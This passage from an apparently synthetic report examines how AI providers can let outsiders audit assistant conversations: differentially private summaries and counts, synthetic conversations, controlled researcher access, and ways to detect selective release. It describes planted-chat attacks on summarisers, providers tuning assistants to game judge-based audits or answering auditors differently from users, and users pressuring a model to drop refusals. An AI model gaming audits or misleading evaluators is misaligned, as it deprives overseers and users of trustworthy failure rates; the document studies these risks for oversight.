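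Noise obscures rare failures much more than common ones. Suppose a sample of 100,000 conversations contains 10 cases of a failure. With ε = 1 per conversation, Laplace noise of about 1.4 is smaller than the sampling error of 3.2. But if the provider samples users and takes up to 20 conversations from each, one person could account for 20 cases. Protecting each person rather than each conversation then requires noise of about 28, which is too much for a reader to tell 10 cases from none. The provider could avoid this by counting affected users instead of affected conversations, because each user adds at most 1 to that total.

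Oversampling suspicious conversations also increases the effect of noise. In the earlier design with 10,000 flagged and 90,000 unflagged draws, each unflagged conversation in the sample represents 1,100. Noise of 1.4 on each group's count would therefore add an error of about 1,560 to an estimate of 10,000 failures, raising the relative standard error from 17 to 23 per cent. The increase would be negligible if the provider kept secret which conversations were drawn and adjusted for sampling as OpenAI does.

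When an auditor can name a failure in advance, adding noise to its count therefore reduces accuracy only slightly. The provider can also publish the scale of the noise, since the privacy guarantee does not depend on hiding it, and readers can then include it in their margins of error.

### Group summaries with a formal guarantee

Noisy counts are no help with problems that nobody has thought to name. For those, Urania, the Google system that Liu and colleagues describe, produces group summaries like Clio's under differential privacy. It works in four steps:

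1. A model turns each conversation into an embedding.
2. A private version of k-means finds the centres of the groups, with enough noise that no single conversation affects them much. Each conversation then joins the group with the nearest centre.
3. The software adds noise to each group's size and drops the group if the noisy size is too small. A language model picks up to five keywords for each of several conversations in the group, all from a fixed list. The software counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most frequent.
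4. A language model writes a summary from those keywords alone.

The last model never receives a conversation, so instructions planted in conversations cannot reach it. An attacker who plants 49 chats can put a keyword into the summary, but the attacker already knows that keyword. The noise limits how much the summary can reveal about the fiftieth chat.

This protection also removes much of the evidence. From the keywords "medication", "dose" and "illness", a model might write "Users ask about medication during illness", but the keywords would not reveal that an assistant had given dangerous advice. The method can also report groups that contain no conversations, because noise sometimes raises an empty group's count above the minimum size. Urania gives these groups random keywords, since dropping them would reveal that they were empty.

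Liu and colleagues compared Urania with Simple-Clio, their own simplified version of Clio, on LMSYS-Chat-1M. They measured how many of the topics in Simple-Clio's summaries also appeared in Urania's. The total privacy budgets below include 1 for the group sizes and 1 for the list of keywords.

| ε for grouping | ε for keywords | Total ε | Topics preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | No noise | No limit | 91% |
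| 10 | 5 | 17 | 72% |
| 8 | 4 | 14 | 46% |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 27% |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 8% |

Even the strictest of these settings has a weaker formal guarantee than ε = 2, and it loses over nine-tenths of the topics. The number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300 between the weakest setting and the strictest. At first, coverage fell faster than the number of groups. Lowering the total from 17 to 14 removed 11 per cent of the summaries but 36 per cent of the topic coverage. Liu and colleagues suspect that the private grouping step systematically drops certain kinds of conversation, but could not determine which. An auditor would need to know which kinds are dropped, because the missing conversations might be the ones with unusual failures.

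Language models that compared the two sets of summaries chose Urania's in 62 to 70 per cent of cases, possibly only because short, general summaries read well. When a model scored each summary separately on a scale from 1 to 5, both systems' summaries averaged below 1.4.

The direct test of privacy was also limited. Knop and Liu (2025), in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*, describe an attack designed to detect whether a particular sensitive conversation was in the data. It scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against Simple-Clio, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. Because the attack barely worked on either system, the result is weak evidence of how they would withstand a determined attacker. The planted-chat attack by Annamalai and colleagues is better evidence that the formal guarantee makes a practical difference.

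Urania's guarantee covers individual conversations, so people who have many conversations get weaker protection. Liu and colleagues leave user-level protection as an open problem.

### Starting from the auditor's questions

A different approach is to decide what auditors want to know before using any of the privacy budget. *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, October 2026) starts with a list of questions about the whole dataset. A model works out which attributes are needed to answer them, such as the type of request and the type of reply. The system then builds a hierarchy of categories for each attribute, sorts the conversations into them and releases a synthetic table. Each row looks like the labels for one conversation but does not belong to a real one. The software generates the rows to match noisy counts of the real labels and their combinations, so readers can ask, for example, which types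 of reply most often follow medical questions.

Categories come from two sources. A model proposes some after reading the private conversations, and the software keeps a category only if its noisy count exceeds this threshold:

threshold = 1 + σ × z

Here z is the point that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability δ. With σ = 10 and δ = 1 in a million, the threshold is about 49 conversations, so a failure with 10 cases would almost never pass. A second model therefore suggests further categories from general knowledge, without reading the conversations. These categories don't have to be discovered in the private data, so an auditor who already suspects a particular failure can have it included from the start.

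Chen and colleagues compared SHIP with Urania and two simpler systems. Flat-Open discovers its categories in the private data, and Flat-Close uses categories chosen in advance, but neither arranges them in a hierarchy. A language model answered factual questions about WildChat using only what each system had released. The results show the share of correct answers:

| ε | Urania | Flat-Close | Flat-Open | SHIP |
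|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0% | 35.0% | 45.3% | 63.0% |
| 5 | 7.3% | 38.7% | 46.3% | 53.3% |
| 10 | 7.0% | 38.7% | 45.3% | 58.7% |

SHIP was clearly the best, but it still got more than a third of the questions wrong at every setting. A larger privacy budget did not reliably improve results, and SHIP's best result came at the strictest privacy setting. Differences in how the models chose and applied the categories probably affected the answers more than the noise did. Urania's low scores are unsurprising, since its summaries contain few of the numbers needed to answer these questions.

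The comparison favours SHIP in two ways. Chen and colleagues designed the system to answer a set list of questions and then tested it on that task. The reference labels also use a three-level hierarchy like SHIP's, and the possible bias from this has not been measured. An exploratory test, in which auditors looked for problems they had not anticipated, might have produced a different ranking.

SHIP also failed to preserve the order of topics in invented conversations that moved between several topics. Even with ε = 10, the released data contained too many short sequences and lost the long ones, because each long sequence was rare even though its topics were common. For the same reason, an audit of such data could miss important failures that develop over many turns, such as an assistant gradually agreeing with a delusion.

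### Making synthetic conversations

A table of labels contains no conversations for an auditor to read. Synthetic conversations seem to solve this, because once a model has learned from the real ones under differential privacy, it can write as many new ones as people want without using any more of the privacy budget.

One family of methods trains the model directly on the private conversations. For each conversation, the software calculates a gradient, which is the change to the model's parameters that would make that text more likely. It clips each gradient to a maximum length to limit how much one conversation can affect the model. It then sums the gradients, adds noise to hide each conversation's remaining influence, and updates the model with the result.

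Private evolution avoids training on the private text. *DP-RFT* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a leading version, Aug-PE. An ordinary language model writes a batch of candidate texts, and each private text counts as one vote for the candidate most similar to it. The software adds noise to the votes, and the model writes variations on the winners over several rounds. The model never improves, so its output can remain generic.

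DP-RFT uses similar votes to train the model. Every candidate gets a score for its similarity to each private text, capped at a value c. The software adds up each candidate's scores, adds noise, and uses the result as a reward in reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues tested this on medical abstracts, news articles, meeting transcripts and WildChat, and found that the synthetic texts were more faithful than Aug-PE's. They measured faithfulness by how similar the synthetic texts were to the real ones, and by how well small models trained on the synthetic texts predicted the next word of real ones. These are reasonable tests of style and subject matter, but neither measures an assistant's mistakes.

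Rare failures are hard to preserve because the reward is an average over all the private texts. If a failure appears in ten conversations out of 100,000, those ten contribute almost nothing to the average. Their combined scores come to at most 10c, while the noise has a standard deviation of σc√b, where σ is a chosen noise level and b is the number of candidates in the batch. With σ = 1 and b = 100, the standard deviation is also 10c, as large as the most those ten conversations could contribute. Because the failure barely changes the reward, training does little to teach the model to write about it.

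Some methods deliberately avoid rare texts. Bao, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings*, point out that differential privacy alone doesn't prevent a synthetic text from resembling one person's unusual message. Their system keeps only regions of the embedding space that contain many texts, averages the embeddings in each region with noise, and has a model turn the averages back into text. It aims to produce nothing close to a text that has too few neighbours. This is sensible for someone like Ruth, but an auditor searching the output for an unusual medical failure would be looking for the kind of text the system is designed to leave out.

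### What the synthetic text loses

Private synthetic text can look convincing and still lack the facts that an auditor needs. *ContinuousBench* (2026) tested whether a model trained on synthetic text could answer questions about the original documents. Synthetic text made without privacy protection passed on much of the information, but most of it was lost when protection was added, even at ε = 10 and ε = 100. The generators preserved the documents' style, mix of topics and structure, but not the specific facts.

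Clipping seems to be a major cause. A rare name or number is hard for the model to predict, so it produces a large gradient, and clipping cuts large gradients most. The drug and the two doses in Ruth's conversation are details of this kind. A private generator might write a plausible exchange between a worried patient and a polite assistant but change 10 mg to 50 mg, so the synthetic conversation would no longer contain the dangerous advice in the original.

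Differential privacy can also reduce the quality of synthetic text. *Differentially-private text generation degrades output language quality* (2025) examined the length, vocabulary and grammar of texts from privately trained models and found that language quality declined. Readers of synthetic conversations might blame the deployed assistant for clumsy or incomplete replies that the generator introduced.

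Published tests may be too optimistic. *SynBench* warns that language models may have seen the public test data during their original training, which makes the synthetic text look better than it would for private data. WildChat has been public for years, so a good result on it may not carry over to a provider's own logs.

Differential privacy can preserve some rare failures. It must hide a failure that occurs in only one conversation, but a noisy count can report 10 cases with an error of one or two. Generating synthetic conversations is harder, because the model must reproduce the whole variety of human conversation within a limited privacy budget. The provider can preserve a known failure by using part of that budget to measure its rate, then having the generator produce that share of examples. The rate in the synthetic data would then be about right, but it would come from the count, and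 the examples would only illustrate it.

### What invented replies can show

A synthetic conversation normally includes an assistant's reply, but the generator wrote that reply. A competent generator may correct the mistake and tell the invented patient to take more hydrocortisone when ill. A weaker one may invent mistakes that the deployed assistant never made. Running a judge model over these replies would measure the generator's failure rate, so it shouldn't be reported as the assistant's.

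Synthetic conversations are more useful if auditors discard the replies. They can then send the invented user messages to the current version of the assistant and label its answers, much as Sheahan and Carroll did with WildChat. These answers show how the model under test really behaves, and a doctor can read them in full without seeing anything a patient wrote. Auditors can also compare several companies' models on the same messages. The failure rates still depend on how closely the invented messages match real ones, and the rarest and most detailed requests are the most likely to be missing.

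A provider could measure that gap by replaying real and synthetic messages through the same model and publishing a noisy failure count for each. Suppose the judge found 40 cases of unsafe advice about medicines in 100,000 replies to real messages and 5 in 100,000 replies to synthetic ones. Outsiders would know that the synthetic set understated this failure about eightfold. They could still study the five synthetic examples, but they would have to take the failure rate from the published count for real messages.

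## Letting outside researchers query or inspect the data under controls

With controlled access, the real conversations don't have to be published. An approved doctor could read what the assistant told a user about a medication dose and report only whether the advice was safe. The main arrangements for access differ in what outsiders can see and who can reject a proposed study.

| Arrangement | What outsiders see | Who reviews the results | Who can refuse a study |
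|---|---|---|---|
| The provider runs outsiders' questions | Totals and descriptions of groups | The provider | The provider |
| Outsiders work in a secure room or on a secure server | Individual records, or only the output of their own code | Staff of whoever holds the data | The data holder, or a regulator if the law gives it that power |
| An independent body holds a sample | Whatever that body allows | The independent body | The independent body, once the provider has handed over the sample |

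### Anthropic's pilot

In February 2026 Anthropic began working with three outside groups: the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic chose them because they had expertise it lacked, and it already knew them and trusted them to handle the problems of a pilot. It believes no outsiders had previously run public, independent studies on an AI company's own usage data.

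Each study went through the same stages:

1. The researchers wrote a proposal and a set of questions for Claude to answer about each conversation. Anthropic's staff helped them phrase the questions for its summarising system, Anthropic Insights.
2. Anthropic ran the questions on WildChat, where the researchers could compare the answers with the text and revise their questions.
3. After a legal and privacy review, Anthropic ran the final questions on about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026.
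4. Anthropic's staff read every group description, and redacted or removed some, before sending the results.
5. The researchers had about 60 days to analyse the results and share a first draft. Anthropic checked how the drafts described the methods and data, and asked for some corrections.

Stanford and Oxford received results from Claude.ai, and METR received results from Claude Code. All the conversations came from the Free, Pro and Max plans, with no Team, Enterprise or API traffic. METR's sample was further limited to people who had let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. It covered dates before and after a model release so that METR could compare use in the two periods.

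The agreements limited Anthropic's review to four matters: user privacy, information that could help people break its usage policies, its own confidential information, and the accuracy of the research. The researchers could otherwise publish whatever they found. These limits are useful, though a company could interpret "confidential information" very broadly. Anthropic's Societal Impacts team made the final decision on what data to share.

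| Partner | Product | Groups redacted or removed | Conversations in those groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Claude.ai | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | Claude.ai | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | Claude Code | 1.8% | 2.96% |

These rates cover only the open-ended groups. Oxford's rate also excludes the one question whose results Anthropic withheld entirely. In the Stanford data, the affected groups were more than twice the average size, so the share of groups alone would understate how much Anthropic changed.

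*Human-AI Collaboration at Scale*, the Stanford group's paper, says that Anthropic removed conversations that broke its usage policies, but Anthropic says it withheld only descriptions of how users got around its safeguards. Removing all the policy violations would leave almost no misuse in the data, whereas the narrower removal Anthropic describes would leave most of it. Anthropic's account fits the results better, because they still include a group of users who pressured Claude to drop a refusal.

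Anthropic published the exact results that the three groups received, so other researchers can reanalyse them.

### What the researchers learned

The Stanford group studied how people divide work with an assistant. Claude judged what would happen if each task went wrong. Of the tasks it could assess, it rated 56 per cent as consequential or high-stakes, for example because they affected other people or were hard to undo. In legal and financial guidance, it rated about 24 per cent as high-stakes. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly give AI work for which they are less accountable.

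Anthropic summarises this as "over half of Claude conversations", but the 56 per cent excludes the 34 per cent of conversations that contained no task to assess. The share of all conversations should be about 37 per cent (0.66 × 56).

Another Stanford result is closer to a failure rate. Claude found something that slowed the user down in 49.7 per cent of conversations. In 8.3 per cent of those, or about 4 per cent of all conversations, it attributed the slowdown to information the assistant had invented. The true rate of invention could be higher, because a false statement that nobody noticed would not visibly slow the user down.

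METR's early results suggest that newer models save programmers more time. Claude estimated how long each task would have taken without AI, and METR found that such estimates correlated with actual times from an earlier study of developers. The Oxford group found that people tended to push back in conversations where Claude refused or disagreed.

### Limits of the pilot

No outsider read a Claude conversation, so the researchers could not check the labels these findings depend on. The Stanford group had tested each question beforehand by labelling ten WildChat conversations by hand and comparing its labels with those of Claude Haiku 4.5. The two sets agreed 56 per cent of the time at first, and the group reworded the questions until the labels always matched. Because the group tuned the questions to those same ten conversations, the final score is weak evidence of accuracy on others. Even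 ten correct answers on new conversations would be compatible with an error rate as high as 26 per cent (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05).

The group then ran the questions on 10,000 WildChat conversations to see whether the answers were spread across the categories. This test can reveal a question that always gets the same answer, but labels assigned at random would have scored close to the maximum.

When questions tuned on WildChat did not work as intended on Claude's traffic, the outside groups could not keep rewording them because each new version would have needed another privacy review.

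The form of the results also limited the analysis. The Stanford group received totals and tables that compared answers to two questions at a time. It could see how often users ran into trouble at each level of stakes, but not whether that pattern differed between countries. It also could not follow a single conversation from beginning to end.

Anthropic describes the pilot as slow and resource-intensive. The Stanford paper appeared in November, nine months after the partnerships began. In August, Oxford and METR were still writing up their results, and Anthropic had not decided whether it could support more studies. Since August, it has invited researchers to register their interest.

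The pilot is also weakened by Anthropic's choice of partners it already trusted, which leaves little evidence of how it would treat a critic. Meta faced the same problem when it worked with outside academics to study Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. The academics had the final say over the papers, but Meta's staff handled the raw data. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, judged the research trustworthy but called the arrangement "independence by permission" and advised against using it as a model.

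### Secure rooms and servers

Statistical agencies have long allowed outsiders to work with confidential records. The US Census Bureau opened its first research data centre in Boston in 1994, and there are now more than 30. A researcher proposes a project, passes a background check and swears an oath of confidentiality. Breaking the oath is punishable by up to five years in prison or a fine of up to $250,000. The researcher can then analyse individual records, without names, but only staff can release results from the system.

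Controlled access has produced findings that published tables could not. In *Who Creates Jobs?* (2013), the economist John Haltiwanger and two colleagues at the Census Bureau used confidential records to follow American firms over time. They found that small firms seemed to create more jobs mainly because many of them were young. Tables that sorted firms only by size could not have separated the effect of size from that of age. The main drawback for researchers is that approval can take many months.

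A provider could set up a similar room for flagged conversations. Reviewing the 174 in the earlier worked example would take a doctor about two working days at five minutes each. Unlike the Census Bureau, which has little stake in whether small or young firms create jobs, an AI provider would be admitting people to judge its own product. Checking tables for small numbers before they leave the room also wouldn't stop a doctor from repeating what they remember about the vet in Glenmarrow. Preventing that depends on the doctor's honesty and the penalty for talking.

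A secure server can instead run an analysis without letting anyone read the text. Microsoft studied workplace Copilot conversations in what it calls an "eyes-off" environment. Counts and colleagues explain that nobody could inspect the raw data, and that totals left the environment only after a privacy and compliance review. Each total covered at least five users from five business customers.

Those researchers were Microsoft employees, but a provider could let outsiders submit code to such a system. The outsiders could then use their own judge model and rerun an analysis with different instructions, which Anthropic's partners could not do. They still could not compare the judge's labels with the conversations.

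Embedded evaluators can have more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. METR publishes its own conclusions, but Anthropic may redact information that is not already public.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was an early product of this access, though it concerns the speed of AI research and not how Claude treats its users. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, but METR had kept the right to tell readers about the redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material. Researchers who study conversations could ask for the same right, so that readers would at least know how much evidence was withheld.

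### An independent holder, and the order for 20 million ChatGPT logs

If an independent body held the sample, the provider could no longer choose who studied it. The provider would draw the sample and transfer it to a university archive or a statistical office, which would approve projects and check what left its servers. Britain's Consumer Data Research Centre, founded in 2014, has held customer data from retailers and other companies in this way. The drawback is a second copy of very sensitive text, held by an organisation most users have never heard of.

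No major AI provider is known to have done this voluntarily, but an American court has forced OpenAI to do something similar. The New York Times and other news organisations, which are suing the company for copyright infringement, asked for 120 million conversations to examine how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. They accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million, which the company's expert considered enough for sound statistics.

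The sample consists of randomly selected consumer conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. It leaves out business, education and API customers, and it probably lacks most chats that users had deleted before May 2025, when the court ordered OpenAI to preserve deleted chats. OpenAI used its own software to remove identifying details.

OpenAI then proposed to search the sample for relevant terms and hand over only the matching conversations. On 7 November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million conversations. OpenAI objected that 99.99 per cent of them were irrelevant to the case. She refused to reconsider, noting that the sample was a small part of the tens of billions of logs OpenAI held, that the company was de-identifying it, and that a protective order restricted its use. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision in January 2026.

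If OpenAI's percentage is right, the sample contains about 2,000 relevant conversations, enough to estimate how common they are with a relative standard error of about 2 per cent. Under OpenAI's proposal, however, the news organisations could not have looked for copied passages that the search terms missed. The court also accepted that conversations without copying could matter to OpenAI's defence that its use of the articles was fair.

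The order shows that a provider can draw and de-identify a sample 80 times as large as each of Anthropic's. It is a poor model for public oversight because the lawyers and experts who receive the conversations may use them only for the lawsuit, and the users had no chance to refuse.

### Researcher access under the EU's Digital Services Act

European law can give researchers access to data without the company's invitation. Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act lets researchers request non-public data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They can request it to study systemic risks, such as harm to elections, children or public health.

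A national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator, handles each application. If it approves the researcher and the project, it sends the company a formal request on the researcher's behalf, as Coimisiún na Meán's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) explains. Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator, decides most cases because so many technology companies have their European base in Ireland.

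The company can ask for changes if it does not have the data, or if access would endanger its security or trade secrets. According to a legal guide on Mondaq, the company can also appeal in Ireland or enter mediation. It may suggest a method of access, such as a secure server, but under the rules on EUR-Lex the regulator decides. Researchers must make their results public free of charge, so the company has no general right to approve them.

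This procedure opened in October 2025 and was slow to produce any data. *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reports that by May 2026 researchers had filed almost 50 requests and none had obtained access. That month the regulators met the companies to help start the first releases (European Commission, 2026, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*). In mid-September there were still no approvals, according to a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS (summarised in Bruns, 2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*).

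DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) describes a team that applied for TikTok data on the first possible day and was rejected about 80 working days later. The application failed on five of seven criteria, although two team members had taken part in a pilot of the procedure. Among other things, the team had not sufficiently shown that it was independent of commercial interests or could keep the data secure. Strict checks are reasonable for data this sensitive, but they favour large institutions with lawyers and certified computer systems. Researchers who want to compare several platforms must also apply separately for each one's data.

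### Whether the Act reaches AI assistants

The Digital Services Act now covers at least part of ChatGPT. The Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, with the extra duties due by January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. It is still unclear which conversations the designation covers.

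Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that ChatGPT's designation under the Digital Services Act rests on its search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. Many conversations involve no web search, but they argue that the chat function could still fall under the Act as a system related to search. However, they note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its private messages.

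The answer would determine what data an auditor of medical advice could request. If only search is covered, the auditor might get data on replies that cite websites but not on cases like Ruth's, where the assistant answered from its training. Even under the wider reading, the auditor would have to show that the data were necessary and proportionate. Counts of unsafe replies, or labels produced on a secure server, would be easier to justify than full transcripts.

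Some AI answers appear inside search engines that the Act already covered. AlgorithmWatch filed one of the first requests under Article 40(4), asking how often people still visit websites after reading Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written answers in its search results. Vermeulen and Lemoine describe the group as already using its access, but Weller's account suggests the request was still waiting for approval.

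A separate rule, Article 40(12), covers data that is already public, and researchers outside universities can use it too. They must disclose their funding and be free of commercial interests, among other conditions that the European Commission (2025) lists. The rule is of little use for auditing an assistant, because most conversations are private. Enforcement has also been slow. The Commission fined X 120 million euros in December 2025, partly for obstructing this kind of research. Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to comply and gave the company another six months to carry it out.

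### American state laws

The main state laws on frontier AI do not give researchers comparable access. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Neither requires them to give researchers a sample of conversations or publish failure rates from ordinary use.

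A narrower California law, SB 243, passed in 2025, does require one figure from real use. From July 2027, operators of companion chatbots must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. The reports must not contain personal information. They won't count users in crisis whom the chatbot failed to refer, so a low number could mean either that few users needed help or that the chatbot often failed to recognise those who did.

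## Preventing and detecting selective release

Researchers with controlled access still depend on the provider for most of what they see, as do readers of published samples, summaries and counts. The provider makes many choices in turning logs into published figures, and it can use those choices to give a false impression without altering any records.

### Where a provider could tilt the picture

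Suppose a provider wants to lower its published rate of unsafe advice about medicines. It has at least eight ways to do so:

- Time window: failure rates vary from week to week, so the provider could publish its best week, or run a more cautious model in a week that it knows auditors will sample.
- Exclusions: it could leave out a small group of conversations in which failures are concentrated.
- Definition of failure: it could count only cases in which the user reports taking the wrong dose, which few people come back to do.
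- Judge's instructions: it could tell the judge model to mark doubtful cases as safe.
- Redactions: it could withhold the worst conversations because they contain health details, which they do.
- Repeated draws: if samples contain ten failures on average, a provider that draws ten samples has an even chance of getting one with five or fewer, and could publish that one.
- Publication: it could release figures after good quarters and nothing after bad ones.
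- Tuning: it could train the model on the kinds of case that auditors count and neglect similar failures elsewhere.

A provider could defend most of these choices individually, but their effects multiply. If five of them each lowered the rate by a fifth, the published rate would be about a third of the true one (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

Meta has adapted to a known audit in a similar way, according to internal documents obtained by Reuters (2025). In 2024 Japanese regulators were searching Meta's Ad Library, a public database of ads on Facebook and Instagram, to check how well the company dealt with scams. Meta's staff identified the search terms people in Japan used most to find fraudulent ads, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted what they found. Within a few months they reported finding fewer than 100 such ads in a week, and none in the last four days of that week. Japan did not impose the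 identity checks on advertisers that Meta had feared. The company then built keyword lists for other countries "meant to mimic what regulators may search for".

Meta replied that this was not misleading, because its staff removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the library. The deletions protected some users. But once Meta had cleaned up the results of those searches, regulators could no longer use them to judge how common scams were elsewhere on the platform.

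*Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (2026) analyses this problem as a game. The auditor announces the procedure, the scoring rule and the pass mark, and the platform then chooses the content that suits it best within those limits. It can replace one item with another equally harmful one that scores better. An AI provider could similarly train its assistant to add "check with your doctor" to every answer about doses. If the judge gave credit for the warning, the published failure rate would fall, but the assistant would still tell Ruth to halve her medication. The instructions should therefore require the judge to give equally dangerous answers the same score, however the assistant words them.

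### The Facebook data for Social Science One

The Meta documents are unusual because they record what the staff intended. Outsiders who find a gap in a dataset usually cannot tell whether it was deliberate. In the best-documented case, Facebook left about half of its US users out of a dataset for academics, probably by mistake.

Facebook supplied the data through Social Science One, a partnership set up to give researchers access to its data. *Cracking Open the News Feed* (Guess, Aslett and colleagues, 2021) describes the dataset as counts of how often people had viewed, clicked and shared about 38 million web links, with noise added under differential privacy. The US figures covered only people who had interacted with political pages enough for Facebook to estimate their political leanings, although Facebook had said they covered all users. Facebook told researchers that the data for other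 countries did not appear to be affected, according to The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021).

Researchers used the data for about two years before anyone noticed the error. *Facebook accidentally gave misinformation about misinformation to researchers* (Smith, 2021) reports that Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino found it by comparing the dataset with figures on popular posts that Facebook had published separately. Facebook had released those figures only that August, in a transparency report, according to Engadget's *Facebook has been giving misinformation researchers incomplete data*. Giglietto could catch the error only because Facebook had released two sets of figures that should have agreed.

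The error affected published results less than one might expect from its size. Guess and colleagues found that their original data contained only 59.1 per cent of views and 77.3 per cent of shares. When they repeated their analysis with the full data, many estimates changed slightly but the patterns remained. The filter had removed similar proportions of credible and low-credibility news, leaving 59.4 per cent and 56.7 per cent of views respectively, so the ratio between the two was wrong by only about 5 per cent.

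The mistake mattered more in another study. In an addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) report that fake news accounted for 10 per cent of clicks in the old data and 7 per cent in the corrected data. The mistake had made Facebook look worse than it was, which is evidence against a deliberate cover-up. Even so, one researcher apparently suspected that Facebook was undermining their work.

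A rule that Facebook had disclosed caused a larger distortion. The dataset included only links that people had shared publicly at least 100 times, and fake news was more likely to pass that threshold. In an independent panel run by the measurement company Nielsen, fake news made up 2.5 per cent of clicks from Facebook. When Allen and colleagues restricted the panel to links in the Facebook dataset, the share rose to 7 per cent. The threshold therefore accounted for that rise, and the hidden error for the further rise to 10 per cent. Because Facebook had disclosed the threshold, the researchers could imitate it and measure its effect.

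The researchers said they had lost months of work and that some doctoral degrees were at risk. One of them, Cody Buntain, told reporters that the researchers "should have demanded more effort to show validity in the data". Meta's terms still leave the risk of flawed data with researchers. The American National Election Studies (ANES, 2023) published a codebook for Facebook data linked to a survey on the 2020 US election, which includes a statement that Meta does not guarantee the data's accuracy or completeness.

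Evidence sometimes becomes unavailable after researchers have used it. An article on the Stanford CIS website reports that after a researcher named Albright published findings based on CrowdTangle, a tool Facebook owned, the company quickly announced that it had "fixed a bug" in the tool. Other researchers could then no longer repeat his analysis, and they could not tell whether Facebook was correcting a fault or hiding a problem. Safeguards against selective release therefore need to preserve enough evidence to settle such questions, whatever the provider's motive.

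### Why a hand-picked sample can look normal

An obvious check is to compare a published sample with what outsiders already know about the users, such as their ages or languages. Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara (2019), in *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling*, showed how a dishonest company could pass it. In their main example, a lender approves one group of applicants 20 percentage points more often than another, and wants to publish 200 of its 1,000 decisions as evidence of fairness. Their software works in two steps:

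1. It fixes how many approvals and refusals to take from each group, so that the approval rates nearly match.
2. Among all the selections that meet those quotas, it finds the one that most resembles the full data in other respects, such as applicants' incomes.

The published gap fell below 10 points. The researchers then tested whether incomes in the published sample differed from those in an independent sample of 200 applicants. With the best choice of quotas, the test flagged a difference about 5 per cent of the time, no more often than it would for an honestly drawn sample.

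Hiding rare failures would be even easier. In a sample of 100,000 conversations, a provider could replace ten containing unsafe advice with ten harmless ones that match them in length, language and subject. The failure count would fall, but almost no other statistic would change. An outsider would need independent evidence about the failures to detect the replacement.

Auditors who send their own questions to a model face a related problem, because the company can give them different answers from those it gives its users. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proves that such manipulation is undetectable if the auditor's only source is an interface that the company controls, and recommends adding a second source, even an imperfect one. A sample of past conversations is harder to manipulate in this way, because the assistant has already answered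 the users before anyone draws the sample. The company could still alter what is logged or choose which logged conversations to release.

### Publishing the plan first

The provider can make many of these choices before it has the data, so that it can't tailor them to the results. Scientists call this pre-registration. The plan would include the frame statement described earlier, the judge model's version and exact instructions, the sample size, the redaction rules and the publication date. If the provider departed from the plan, it would have to report the change and also publish the result under the original rules.

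Registering the definition of failure in advance stops a provider from narrowing it after seeing an embarrassing count. But the provider could still try 20 definitions on last month's log and register the most flattering one, because, unlike most scientists, it already holds years of similar data. Auditors should therefore write the definitions themselves, or at least insist that the same ones apply for several releases.

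A provider can also learn from a public plan which failures to fix. Auditors can avoid this by announcing some questions and sealing others. For the sealed questions, they would publish a commitment (a short code that fixes the wording without revealing it) and disclose the questions themselves only after the sampling period ends. If the announced failures then fell from 40 to 5 per 100,000 while similar sealed ones stayed at 40, readers would know the improvement was narrow. Sealing the questions would also make it harder for attackers to plant conversations that exploit them.

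### Committing to the full log

A commitment to the log works in the same way. The provider uses a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short code. Changing a single comma produces a completely different code, and in practice nobody can find two texts with the same one. A provider could publish one code for its entire log, but checking it would require the entire log. A hash tree solves this by combining the codes in pairs. With four conversations, it looks like this:

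A = hash(code 1, code 2)

B = hash(code 3, code 4)

root = hash(A, B)

The provider publishes only the root. To prove later that conversation 3 was in the log, it supplies code 4 and A. Anyone who has conversation 3 can calculate its code, combine that with code 4 to get B, combine B with A, and check whether the result matches the published root. In a log of 100 million conversations, the proof needs only 27 codes and takes up less than a kilobyte. Web browsers already rely on public hash trees to detect improperly issued website certificates.

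Each record should also include a long random number that the provider shares only with the user. Without it, someone who guessed the exact wording of a short conversation could calculate its code and confirm the guess.

The provider should publish a root every day, soon after the conversations take place, and include every record, even those it will later exclude from the sampling frame. If it waited until the end of the month, it could run its judge first and remove the failures. It must also publish all the roots in one place named in the plan. Otherwise it could prepare several versions of the log and show different ones to different people.

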